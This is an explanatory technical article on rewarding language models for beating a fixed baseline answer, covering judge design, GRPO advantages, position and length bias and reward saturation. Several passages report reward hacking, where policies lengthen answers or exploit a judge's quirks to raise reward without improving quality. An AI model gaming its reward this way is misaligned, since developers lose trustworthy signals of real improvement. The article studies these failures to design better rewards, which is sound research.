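# Rewarding a language model for beating a fixed baseline answer: win-rate rewards, their saturation and the remedies

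## What it means to reward a model for beating a fixed answer

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the highly rewarded ones become more probable. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final result with a known solution or running the code against tests. A short story, a piece of advice or a reply in an open conversation has no answer key. A common substitute is to store one answer to each prompt, have a second language model compare every new answer with the stored one, and give a reward when the new answer wins.

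The policy is the language model being trained. The judge is a model that compares two answers to a prompt and outputs either which one is better or the probability that one of them is better. The baseline answer is the stored answer that the policy's answer is compared with, and researchers also call it the anchor, the reference or the opponent's response. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the policy's answer, with a tie counting as half a win. A win-rate reward is the judge's verdict on whether the policy's answer beats the baseline answer, or the probability it outputs that it does.

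### One training step

Suppose the prompt asks for a 300-word story about a man who returns a library book forty years late. The training data already contains a baseline story for that prompt. The policy writes eight stories of its own. They differ because a language model draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes. One story opens at the returns desk, and another is about the librarian.

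The judge then compares each of the eight new stories with the baseline story. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a working prompt for such comparisons. The prompt labels Response A as a model-generated answer and Response B as a high-quality reference answer. The judge must compare them step by step, without favouring either for its position or length, and finish with a verdict of A or B, so it cannot declare a tie. The labels also reveal which answer is the reference, which could well bias the verdict towards it.

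Say the new stories win five comparisons and lose three. Each win earns a reward of 1 and each loss earns 0. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, which is also the policy's win rate on this prompt.

The next calculation comes from GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It converts each reward into a group-relative advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an answer did than the other answers to the same prompt:

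$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The standard deviation of five ones and three zeros is about 0.484. A winning story gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77, and a losing story gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29. Each loss carries more weight than each win here because losses are rarer, and the eight advantages add up to zero. The policy must write several answers per prompt because a single answer's reward would equal its group mean, and the policy would learn nothing from it. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers for each mathematics question.

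GRPO gives every token in a story the story's advantage, then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. This is coarse, because a weak first paragraph in a winning story gets the same +0.77 as the good ending. A clipping rule keeps the change small. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20 percent, from its value when the policy wrote the story, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.

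The baseline story affects the policy only through the pattern of wins and losses, and never appears in the policy's input.

### The baseline answer, the starting model and the group mean

The words "baseline" and "reference" are ambiguous in this literature. "Baseline" often means a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward, such as the group mean of 0.625 above. "Reference" may mean the stored answer or a frozen copy of the policy from before training, which DeepSeek's researchers call the reference model. "Starting model" is a clearer name for that frozen copy.

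A KL penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In *DeepSeekMath* the estimate for each token is ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the starting model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. If the starting model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.4, then ρ is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. If the two probabilities are equal, the estimate is zero. DeepSeek's researchers multiplied the penalty by 0.04 and put it in the training objective separately from the reward, so the advantages do not include it. In an iterative version of the method, they also replaced the frozen starting model with the current policy at the start of each round.

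The difference between the baseline answer and the starting model is easy to see in the objective that Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, set for their policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(y \succ y^{*} \mid q)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\right]$$

Here q is the prompt, y the policy's answer, y* the baseline answer, π the policy, π_ref the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. If y* were a better library story, some of the five wins would become losses. Replacing π_ref with a different model would change the penalty but none of the eight verdicts.

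This objective doesn't include the group mean, which the algorithm recalculates for each group from the policy's own answers. Some algorithms don't use a group mean at all. Xu and colleagues used a version of PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method in which a separate value model predicts the reward and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with that prediction. The win-rate reward works with both PPO and GRPO. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Writing-RL*, a training method for long-form writing, on a model with 7 billion parameters and got average benchmark scores of 84.49 with PPO and 84.51 with GRPO.

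The baseline answer may come from the starting model. Lei and colleagues, for example, included an answer from the untrained policy among their stored answers. Even then, the baseline answer is a single fixed text, whereas the starting model can assign a probability to any text.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Many of the methods and proofs in this area rest on an assumption about how judges behave. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a single quality score and that the probability of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

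$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(s(q,y_1) - s(q,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a new library story scores 1.5 and the baseline story scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the new story wins with a probability of about 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example that shows how restrictive the assumption is. If answer A beats B with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability of about 0.778. The odds multiply: 1.5 to 1 times 2.33 to 1 is 3.5 to 1. A judge that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would violate the assumption, because giving each answer a single score cannot produce circular preferences.

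Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley-Terry assumption, and with no KL penalty in the objective, the best possible policy is the same whichever baseline answers one picks, and that this policy also has the highest attainable win rate against all other policies. They point out that real preferences need not satisfy the assumption. The theorem also describes the policy at the end of a perfect optimisation, and a real training run may stop far short of that.

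### Why compare answers instead of scoring them

A judge could simply give each story a score. The classic recipe, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), is close to this. Developers collect pairs of answers that people have ranked, train a reward model on those pairs, and then use the model to give any new text a single score.

Absolute scores have no stable meaning. Xu and colleagues argue that these scores are poorly calibrated across prompts, so the training algorithm may respond wrongly to their size. The same score on a poem and on a piece of legal advice may reflect different levels of quality. *UniCreative* (2026) makes the same case for creative writing, where "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise uses a judge that compares answers for tasks with no checkable answer, arguing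 that these tasks benefit from relative judgments.

Those are mostly arguments, but Lei and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model once with a judge that gave marks and once with a judge that compared each answer with a stored one. On WritingBench, a writing test scored out of 100, the model scored 83.71 before training, 84.50 after training on marks and 86.98 after training on comparisons. The gap between the two methods is large compared with the spread between repeated evaluations, which was about a quarter of a point at most. However, only the comparing judge saw a good answer alongside the one it was judging, so the experiment supports using comparison and a baseline answer together but doesn't show how much each contributed.

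ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports that a comparing judge also made training more stable, particularly when open-ended tasks were mixed with mathematics and code. The paper suggests that such a judge produces fewer extreme scores than a conventional reward model, so its rewards conflict less with those from the answer checkers.

A stored baseline also reduces the number of judgments needed. Comparing eight answers with one baseline takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair of the eight takes 28.

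### Where baseline answers come from, and who trains this way

The simplest source of baseline answers is the starting model, which can answer every prompt once before training begins. Stronger models can also supply them. Lei and colleagues collected answers from their starting model and from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, then ranked them by quality. People can also write or select baseline answers. For *RLMR* (2025), a project on creative writing, human experts picked the best response from each of several sets without knowing where the responses came from. *RLMR* used these answers to measure the trained model's win rate and took its training reward from other sources. A baseline answer used only for testing, never for reward, is called a held-out baseline.

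Self-play, as in *Writing-Zero* (2025), does not need stored answers. It compares each of the policy's answers with the policy's other samples or with answers from earlier versions of the policy.

At least two large training efforts have reported using a reward based on a fixed stored answer. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax's technical report on its reasoning model of the same name, describes one. Part of the model's general training set of 25,000 samples consisted of tasks, such as creative writing, that have no correct answer. MiniMax had various models, its own and other companies', write candidate answers to these prompts and checked their quality. It selected the most suitable baseline answer with a Swiss-round scoring system, a tournament format that pairs entrants with similar records. During training, the judge scored the policy's answer −1 if it was worse than the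 baseline answer, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better.

MiniMax also found that its judge favored longer answers regardless of quality, a well-known weakness of such judges. Fixing the judge before training often failed to prevent the problem, so the company watched for growing answer length during training and recalibrated the judge when it saw the policy exploiting the bias. Evaluators face the same problem and usually use a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted to remove the judge's bias toward length.

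The more recent case is *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model from the company StepFun with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active at a time. StepFun's judge reasons about the policy's answer and a fixed reference, then gives a confidence that the policy's answer wins. StepFun converts this confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate, which serves as the reward. It lowers the confidence for excessive length and gives no reward to answers with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. Each round of sampling for these tasks produces 4,096 answers, eight for each of 512 prompts. StepFun trains a separate model to predict rewards, as Xu and colleagues do, and does not use GRPO.

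*Seed1.5-Thinking* is a less certain third case. ByteDance trained this 200-billion-parameter model on creative writing, translation and role-play, using the judge's probability of a "yes" as the reward. The paper credits the judge's design to Xu and colleagues, whose method relies on a stored answer, but it describes the comparison only as one between two responses, so neither response may have been fixed.

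All of this is good evidence that developers use the method at scale, but not that it beats the alternatives. Each of these companies combined it with answer checkers and other rewards, so the finished model's test scores reflect all of them together.

### Two problems

A baseline answer stays the same while the policy improves, so the policy may eventually win nearly every comparison. In this state, called saturation, the reward hardly distinguishes one answer from another. If all eight library stories beat the baseline story, each earns 1, their mean is 1, and no story has an advantage over the rest.

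The other problem is baseline overfitting, where the policy gets better at beating one particular baseline answer but not other answers. For example, if the judge always marks down the baseline library story for its abrupt ending, the policy might learn to write long farewells. Its win rate would rise just as it would if the stories had improved.

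## Turning a judge's comparison into a reward

The developer has to turn a judge's comparison into a number before an algorithm can learn from it. This involves choosing whether to use the judge's verdict or its probability, whether to show the judge the two answers in one order or both, how many times to ask, and how to handle the length of the answers.

### A hard verdict or a probability

The simplest reward is the judge's verdict. Lei and colleagues give the policy's answer 1 if the judge prefers it to the baseline answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), which trains a policy against answers from several other models, uses only 1 and 0. Xu and colleagues use a probability instead. They ask their judge whether one answer is better than the other and read the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no".

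A verdict doesn't show how close the comparison was. Suppose the judge gives the eight library stories winning probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. As verdicts, these are five wins and three losses, so the story at 0.55 gets the same advantage, +0.77, as the story at 0.95. If the probabilities are the rewards, their mean is about 0.57 and their standard deviation about 0.23. The best story now gets +1.63. The story at 0.55 gets −0.08, even though it beat the baseline story, because its probability is slightly below the group's average.

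Probabilities also agree better with human judgments. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared taking a judge's most likely judgment with averaging all its possible judgments, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases on two sets of comparisons that people had labelled. The most likely judgment was too often a tie, which missed slight preferences.

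This advantage shrinks when the judge reasons before answering. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before choosing between two answers, it put almost all its probability on one verdict, and the standard deviation of its judgments on one of the test sets fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some small judges still need the reasoning. On the other test set, Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, picked the better of two answers 75.4 percent of the time with reasoning and 33.4 percent without it.

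Evidence from training points the other way. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot for emotional support and watched for reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving its answers. With the reward model WorldPM, a reward of 1 or 0 delayed hacking compared with a continuous reward. They suggest that a finely graded reward is easier to exploit. For example, a few extra words might raise a probability from 0.70 to 0.72 but would seldom turn a loss into a win. This is only one experiment, and its reward model strongly favoured longer answers. Still, it tested the reward while a policy was optimising against it, whereas Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed pairs of answers.

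### One order of presentation or both

Judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which is called position bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found it in Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported that most judges favour the first answer. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reversing the order of the answers changed one 7-billion-parameter judge's score on a test by 46.2 points. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

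Lei and colleagues use the bias deliberately. They always put the policy's answer second, expecting the judge to favour the baseline answer because it comes first, so the policy has to write something clearly better to win. This also halves the number of judge calls, because the judge sees each pair in only one order.

The Bradley-Terry model makes the effect easy to calculate. Let b be the advantage that the baseline answer gets from its position:

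$$P(y \succ y^{*}) = \sigma\big(s(y) - s(y^{*}) - b\big)$$

If the handicap b is 1, a policy answer exactly as good as the baseline answer wins 27 percent of the time, because the handicap has the same effect as raising the baseline answer's quality score by one point. If b is −1, the same policy answer wins 73 percent of the time.

Lei and colleagues cite the 2023 finding to support their assumption, but their judge was Qwen-Plus, and newer judges don't all favour the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries in both orders and counted the cases where a judge chose the same position both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 795 such cases and GPT-4o-mini in 273 of 300, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to neutral. With a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, placing the policy's answer second would inflate its win rate, so the policy would reach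 saturation sooner.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks. That figure is hard to interpret because Yagubyan shuffled the answers between trials, yet the recorded verdicts rarely changed. A judge that consistently preferred one answer should have alternated between first and second place. A developer who wants to use position as a handicap should measure the chosen judge's bias with the actual prompt.

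Another option is to randomise the order, as *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* does when collecting rewards. Over many comparisons, the bias then favours neither side. But if the order varies within a group, the bias can still distort the comparison between answers. With b equal to 1, two equally good stories could have winning probabilities of 27 and 73 percent purely because of their positions, and their group-relative advantages would differ as if one story were better. Using one order for the whole group avoids this.

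Xu and colleagues judge every pair in both orders and average the results:

$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid \text{is } y \text{ better than } y^{*}?) + p(\text{no} \mid \text{is } y^{*} \text{ better than } y?)\,\big]$$

If the policy copies the baseline answer word for word, the two questions are identical. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" to that question add up to 1, so their average, which is the reward, is exactly 0.5. Averaging also cancels any general tendency of the judge to say "yes".

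The judge's training also targeted the order bias. The training data contained each pair in both orders, and a penalty applied when the judge's probabilities were inconsistent between them. After this training, averaging the two orders improved accuracy only slightly. On prompts similar to the training data, the judge was right 68.3 and 68.4 percent of the time in the two single orders and 69.5 percent with the average. On less familiar prompts, the average scored 74.4 percent, no better than the better single order. A judge without such training may well gain more from averaging.

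### One vote or several

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict, and on 28 percent of the tasks the share was above 20 percent. Setting the models to choose their most likely output reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. On average, it took 11 votes for a majority to match the 50-vote result with 95 percent probability.

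The study is small, and its rates are probably higher than they would be for random pairs of answers, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. But they may be a fair guide to the middle of a training run, when the policy's answers are about as good as the baseline.

Averaging several votes reduces the random part of the error. If a judge prefers an answer with probability p, the average of K independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. For p = 0.7, the standard deviation falls from about 0.46 with one vote to about 0.14 with 11. The average also preserves the margin, so seven wins out of 11 give a reward of 0.64, whereas a majority verdict would give 1.

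Repeated votes are largely unnecessary when the judge answers without reasoning, because one call gives the probability of "yes" that the average of many votes would approach. When a judge reasons first, that probability depends on the reasoning it wrote in that call, so only repeated calls can show how much the verdict varies.

Repeated calls are expensive. Judging eight answers with 11 votes each, in both orders, takes 176 calls per prompt instead of eight. Lei and colleagues spent about $54 on judging in each training run. At the same price per call, 11 votes would cost about $600, and 11 votes in both orders about $1,200. That money could instead buy single votes on many more answers, which also averages out random errors over training.

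More votes do not correct errors that the judge makes consistently. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on only 76 percent of tasks, and paraphrasing the prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

### A guard on length

Even a mild preference for long answers in a judge can matter during training, because the policy can keep lengthening its answers for as long as doing so increases its reward. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomised the order of answers and found that the longer one won 53.7 percent of about 149,000 comparisons, which an evaluator could reasonably call a mild preference.

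In the *Echo-N1* experiments, the policy's answers grew to the maximum length allowed within a few steps when WorldPM supplied the reward. The team traced the problem to WorldPM's training data, in which the preferred answers were usually longer. WorldPM failed on the policy's new answers even though it had scored 98 percent on a test set of existing preference pairs. The team's own judge scored 93.3 percent, but it had to choose correctly with the two answers shown in either order to score a point.

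Zhao and colleagues set the reward to 0 if the policy's answer is more than 300 words longer than its opponent's. This limit is proportionally looser for short texts than for long ones. A policy competing with a 300-word library story could write twice as much without penalty, while one competing with a 3,000-word report could write only a tenth more.

Their results suggest that the guard left a good deal of room for exploitation, even though it denied a reward to any answer that ran more than 300 words over. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 500 steps against answers from a 14-billion-parameter model, then tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The win rate rose from 33.35 to 48.20 percent, but the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the length of answers, rose only from 33.59 to 35.84 percent.

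### How strong is the case for comparing?

These complications would matter less if comparisons were clearly a better source of reward than scores. In an experiment by Lei and colleagues, training on comparisons beat training on scores, but only the comparing judge saw a reference answer. A third run, in which the judge gave scores with the reference in view, would have separated the effect of comparing from the effect of seeing the reference.

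Another reason for caution is that Qwen-Plus both wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons in that experiment, so it may have rewarded writing that resembled its own. The reported spread also comes from evaluating each trained model three times, so it does not measure how much the result would vary across repeated training runs. However, when Lei and colleagues trained their full method with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average score over three benchmarks was almost the same, 84.30 against 84.49. They also report an agreement of 0.75 between their judge and human judges.

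Zhao and colleagues tried to measure the advantage of comparing answers over scoring them. Experts rated 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5. Qwen3-14B then rated the same pieces and separately compared pairs of them. Zhao and colleagues concluded that direct comparison was 4.5 times less noisy than ranking by scores.

The calculation behind that figure has two parts. For the scores, they fitted a line relating the judge's ratings to the experts'. The slope was 0.028, so a difference of one full point in the experts' ratings corresponded to 0.028 points in the judge's. They multiplied the remaining scatter, 0.707, by the square root of 2, because a ranking involves two scores, and divided by the slope. The result was a noise level of about 35.65. For the comparisons, they used a model in which the probability of choosing the better text is

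$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta q}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Δq is the gap in expert ratings, σ is the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a gap of one point the judge was right 55.1 percent of the time, which implies a noise level of 7.85. Dividing 35.65 by 7.85 gives 4.5.

The difference is much less impressive when expressed as accuracy. In the same model, a noise level of 35.65 means being right 51.1 percent of the time at a gap of one point, so the 4.5-fold reduction raises accuracy from 51 to 55 percent, where chance is 50. The ratio is also unstable. The judge's scores explained only 0.3 percent of the variation, which is barely distinguishable from no relationship, and dividing by a slope so close to zero can produce almost any large number.

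The comparisons also fail to behave as the model predicts. If σ were constant, accuracy would climb steadily as the gap widened:

| Gap in expert rating | Pairs | Accuracy of comparison | Implied noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 288 | 55.1% | 7.85 |
| 2 points | 209 | 63.5% | 5.80 |
| 3 points | 125 | 64.4% | 8.13 |
| 4 points | 53 | 56.2% | 25.53 |

At the widest gap, where the experts rated one text excellent and the other poor, the judge did little better than chance. The noise advantage there is 1.4-fold, not 4.5-fold. That row has only 53 pairs, so the fall in accuracy could be partly luck. The four rows also cover only 675 of the study's 1,037 pairs. The results suggest that Qwen3-14B was a poor judge of creative writing by either method, though slightly better when comparing.

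The training results in *Elo-Evolve* are also inconclusive. After 100 steps, each of the three policies trained against a fixed opponent had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than the policy trained on scores, with or without length control. By step 500, the policy trained on scores had the highest length-controlled win rate, at 37.41 percent, while the other three were between 34.26 and 35.84 percent. The scores came from WorldPM and the comparisons from Qwen3-14B, so this experiment too changed the judge along with the method.

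Comparisons can be more vulnerable than absolute scores to features that judges like but that don't improve an answer. When *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added such features, they reversed about 35 percent of pairwise preferences but only 9 percent of judgments based on absolute scores. This is worrying for a reward, because training reinforces whatever features the judge likes. Scores have order effects too. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the scoring criteria changed the winning answer on roughly a quarter of prompts.

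Xu and colleagues ran the largest direct test, on a 70-billion-parameter model. Compared with ordinary PPO and a conventional reward model, their method raised the overall score on ByteDance's internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3. The biggest gains were in language tasks, reasoning and long texts. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. Instruction following improved from 84.3 to 86.7 on one test, but programming fell from 47.4 to 45.9 on another.

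Besides changing the reward, Xu and colleagues gave the baseline answer to the value model, which predicts the reward during PPO. In tests on a smaller model, withholding the baseline answer from the value model and training the value model on an approximation of the reward lowered the reasoning score from 39.5 to 36.8. Some of the overall gain may therefore depend on setting up the value model correctly. GRPO has no value model, so a developer using it wouldn't face this problem.

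*Echo-N1* comes closer to isolating the effect of the baseline answer, because both of its runs used the same reward model, WorldPM. In one run the reward was WorldPM's raw score for the policy's answer, and in the other it was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer was better than a fixed reference answer. The fixed reference delayed reward hacking from about 3,000 samples to about 4,000 but did not prevent it.

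Even this comparison is confounded, because a raw score can rise without limit while a probability cannot exceed 1, and that limit may have caused some of the delay. Training with the team's own judge, which reasons about the policy's answer and the reference together, was steady and avoided the sudden growth in length. This result supports using a better judge at least as much as it supports using a reference answer.

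### What the reward optimises

Zhang and Ranganath offer a theoretical argument for rewarding wins. They ask which ways of evaluating a model follow from preference data alone, and prove that the only ones are forms of win rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \mu}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid q)\big)\Big]$$

Here μ is the source of the comparison answers, and h is any strictly increasing function of the probability of winning. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary win rate. A fixed baseline answer is the special case where μ always returns the same text.

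The proof relies on two conditions. First, when there is only one prompt, one answer and one comparison answer, a higher probability of winning must mean a better evaluation. Second, the evaluation must be a weighted average over prompts, policy answers and comparison answers. For example, if a policy writes one kind of answer 30 percent and another 70 percent of the time, those must be the weights.

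The averaging condition excludes many measures a developer might want to use, such as the quality of a policy's worst answers or the variety of its stories. The theorem also supports measuring win rate without giving a reason to prefer any particular baseline answer.

Their theorem states that, under the Bradley-Terry model, every baseline answer leads to the same best policy. Whatever the baseline answer's score, an answer with a higher score is more likely to beat it, so the best policy always writes the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The result holds only if there is no KL penalty, the quality scores are finite, the function h always increases and the model can represent the best policy. If the judge's preferences are circular, different baseline answers can lead to different best policies.

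Most training runs break at least one of these conditions, because they include a KL penalty. Zhang and Ranganath give the best policy for that case:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \mu}\big[h(P(y \succ y_0 \mid q))\big]\Big)$$

When the reward is the winning probability, the baseline answer affects the final policy as well as the course of training. Suppose two stories have quality scores of 1 and 2, the starting model is equally likely to write either, and β is 0.1. Against a baseline story with a score of 0, their winning probabilities are 0.73 and 0.88, and the best policy writes the better story about 4.5 times as often as the other. Against a baseline story with a score of 1.5, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, and the ratio rises to about 11.6.

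A hard verdict can also break the condition that the reward always increases with the judge's probability that an answer beats the baseline. If the judge gives 1 whenever this probability is above one half, the reward jumps once and is otherwise flat. Every policy whose answers all beat the baseline then earns the maximum, whether they win narrowly or easily. Drawing the verdict at random according to the judge's probability avoids this, because the average verdict equals that probability.

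Zhang and Ranganath found that optimising the win rate directly worked less well than their theory suggested. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with PPO on two sets of conversations, comparing each answer with a fresh one from the starting model. They varied the function h, the strength of the KL penalty and the judge. One judge was the same model they used for the final evaluation, so the reward in those runs had no judging error.

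No setting was consistently best. Final win rates against the starting model ranged from about 34 to 70 percent on one dataset and from 44 to 67 percent on the other, so some policies finished worse than they started. The error-free judge did not reliably help. Its best result on the first dataset was 68.4 percent, against 70.5 percent for a learned reward model. The drop in a run's training loss predicted its final win rate better than any of the three choices did. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that optimisation difficulty was the main obstacle, and suggest training from several random seeds. Their model was small by current standards and their comparison answers were not fixed, so the size of the shortfall may differ in a larger run with fixed baseline answers.

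## Why the reward stops informing as the win rate nears 100 percent

When the policy's library stories beat the baseline story 95 or 99 times out of 100, the formula that turns the judge's comparison into a reward affects how much that reward still reveals about the stories' quality.

### Three rewards from one probability

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the winning probability p depends only on the lead Δ, which is the new story's quality score minus the baseline story's. A developer could use p itself as the reward, or its logarithm, or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of each formula gives the extra reward for a small gain in quality:

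$$\frac{dp}{d\Delta} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\log p}{d\Delta} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{d}{d\Delta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1$$

| Winning probability | Slope of the probability | Slope of its logarithm | Slope of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |

At a 99 percent win rate, a small improvement raises the win probability only about 1/25 as much as it does at 50 percent. The logarithm of the win probability also becomes less sensitive near 100 percent, because it cannot rise above zero. It stays sensitive only when the baseline answer is so strong that the policy nearly always loses, whereas the log-odds are equally sensitive at every win rate.

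GRPO, however, divides by the group's standard deviation, so if the gaps between all eight rewards in a group shrink by the same factor, the division cancels the change. But the gaps don't all shrink equally. Take the eight winning probabilities from the earlier example, which ran from 0.95 down to 0.20, and suppose every story's quality score rises by four points. The differences in quality score stay the same, but the probabilities now run from 0.999 to 0.932 and their standard deviation falls from 0.23 to 0.02. The best story's advantage drops from +1.63 to +0.96, while the worst story's goes from −1.57 to −2.21. The gap between the advantages of the two best stories shrinks from 0.64 to 0.17. The policy still learns to avoid its weakest story but learns little about which of the good ones is best.

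The division also magnifies noise. A random error of 0.02 in the judge's probability was less than a tenth of the standard deviation before the improvement, and is now about as large as the standard deviation. Some versions of GRPO leave the division out, including the one that *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used to train a small model on mathematics. In those versions the advantages shrink. They also shrink in PPO, because a win brings no advantage once the value model has learned to predict a win every time.

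With log-odds as the reward, none of this happens. Write s_i for a story's quality score, s̄ for the group's mean score and s* for the baseline story's score. The reward is s_i − s*, and the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(s_i - s^{*}) - (\bar{s} - s^{*})}{\mathrm{std}(s_1,\dots,s_8)} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\mathrm{std}(s_1,\dots,s_8)}$$

The baseline story's score cancels out. In the example, the best story gets +2.00 and the worst −1.43 both before and after the improvement, and a better or worse baseline story would change neither figure. Saturation therefore comes from using a reward with an upper limit, and comparing answers does not cause it by itself. Zhang and Ranganath make the same point about the training objective as a whole. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds of winning equal the average quality score minus a constant, so a developer can leave the comparison answers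 out of the objective.

### Why judges' probabilities rarely allow this escape

Log-odds have no upper limit, which is also their weakness. A probability of 0.98 becomes a reward of 3.9, 0.999 becomes 6.9, and a probability of exactly 1 becomes infinite. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the same problem in training on ranked pairs. If one answer wins every recorded comparison, a developer may wrongly infer that it always wins, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite gap in quality. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents Azar and colleagues' well-known remedy of optimising the plain probability. Both this remedy and capping the judge's probability at, say, 0.99 restore the upper limit, but they also bring back saturation.

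Log-odds would still be useful if judges' probabilities near 1 were accurate, but the evidence suggests they often aren't. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) checked them on 490 pairs of answers. Where the judge's token probabilities gave answer A more than a 0.8 chance of winning, they averaged 0.98, but A won only 61 percent of the time. In log-odds, A's lead was 3.9 by the judge's probabilities, when the true figure was about 0.4.

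Uniform exaggeration would be harmless, because dividing by the standard deviation would remove it. However, Landesberg's judge also put pairs in the wrong order. Answer A won 57 percent of the time when the judge estimated its chance of winning at between 0.2 and 0.4, but only 36 percent when the estimate was between 0.6 and 0.8. These groups were probably small, since most of the estimates were near 0 or 1. Recalibration can't repair such errors. Landesberg proves that applying a strictly increasing function to a judge's scores never changes which answer to a prompt ranks highest.

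Asking the judge to write down a probability worked better. Stated probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.88, and the answer won 76 percent of those comparisons. But written numbers are coarse, and if a judge gives 0.95 to every good story, the stories tie again. In the same study, a judge scoring answers from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values.

The wording of the verdict can also distort token probabilities. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a judge that had to choose one of four verdicts by letter. The three letters it didn't choose had log probabilities between −24 and −30, far below those of punctuation marks and word fragments. A log-odds reward would treat that as a lead of at least 24 points. Reasoning before the verdict causes a different problem. The judge has already decided by the time it writes the verdict, so the verdict token only copies the decision. This explains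 why GPT-4o's judgments lost nearly all their spread when it reasoned first, although Llama-3.1-8B kept about two thirds of its spread in the same experiments by Wang and colleagues.

A judge can even be nearly certain of opposite verdicts on the same pair. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared pairs of search results in both orders. When swapping the order reversed the preference, confidence was above 0.95 in both orders about 75 percent of the time. A developer who showed such a pair in only one order would record a lead of at least 2.9 points for one result, even though the judge couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

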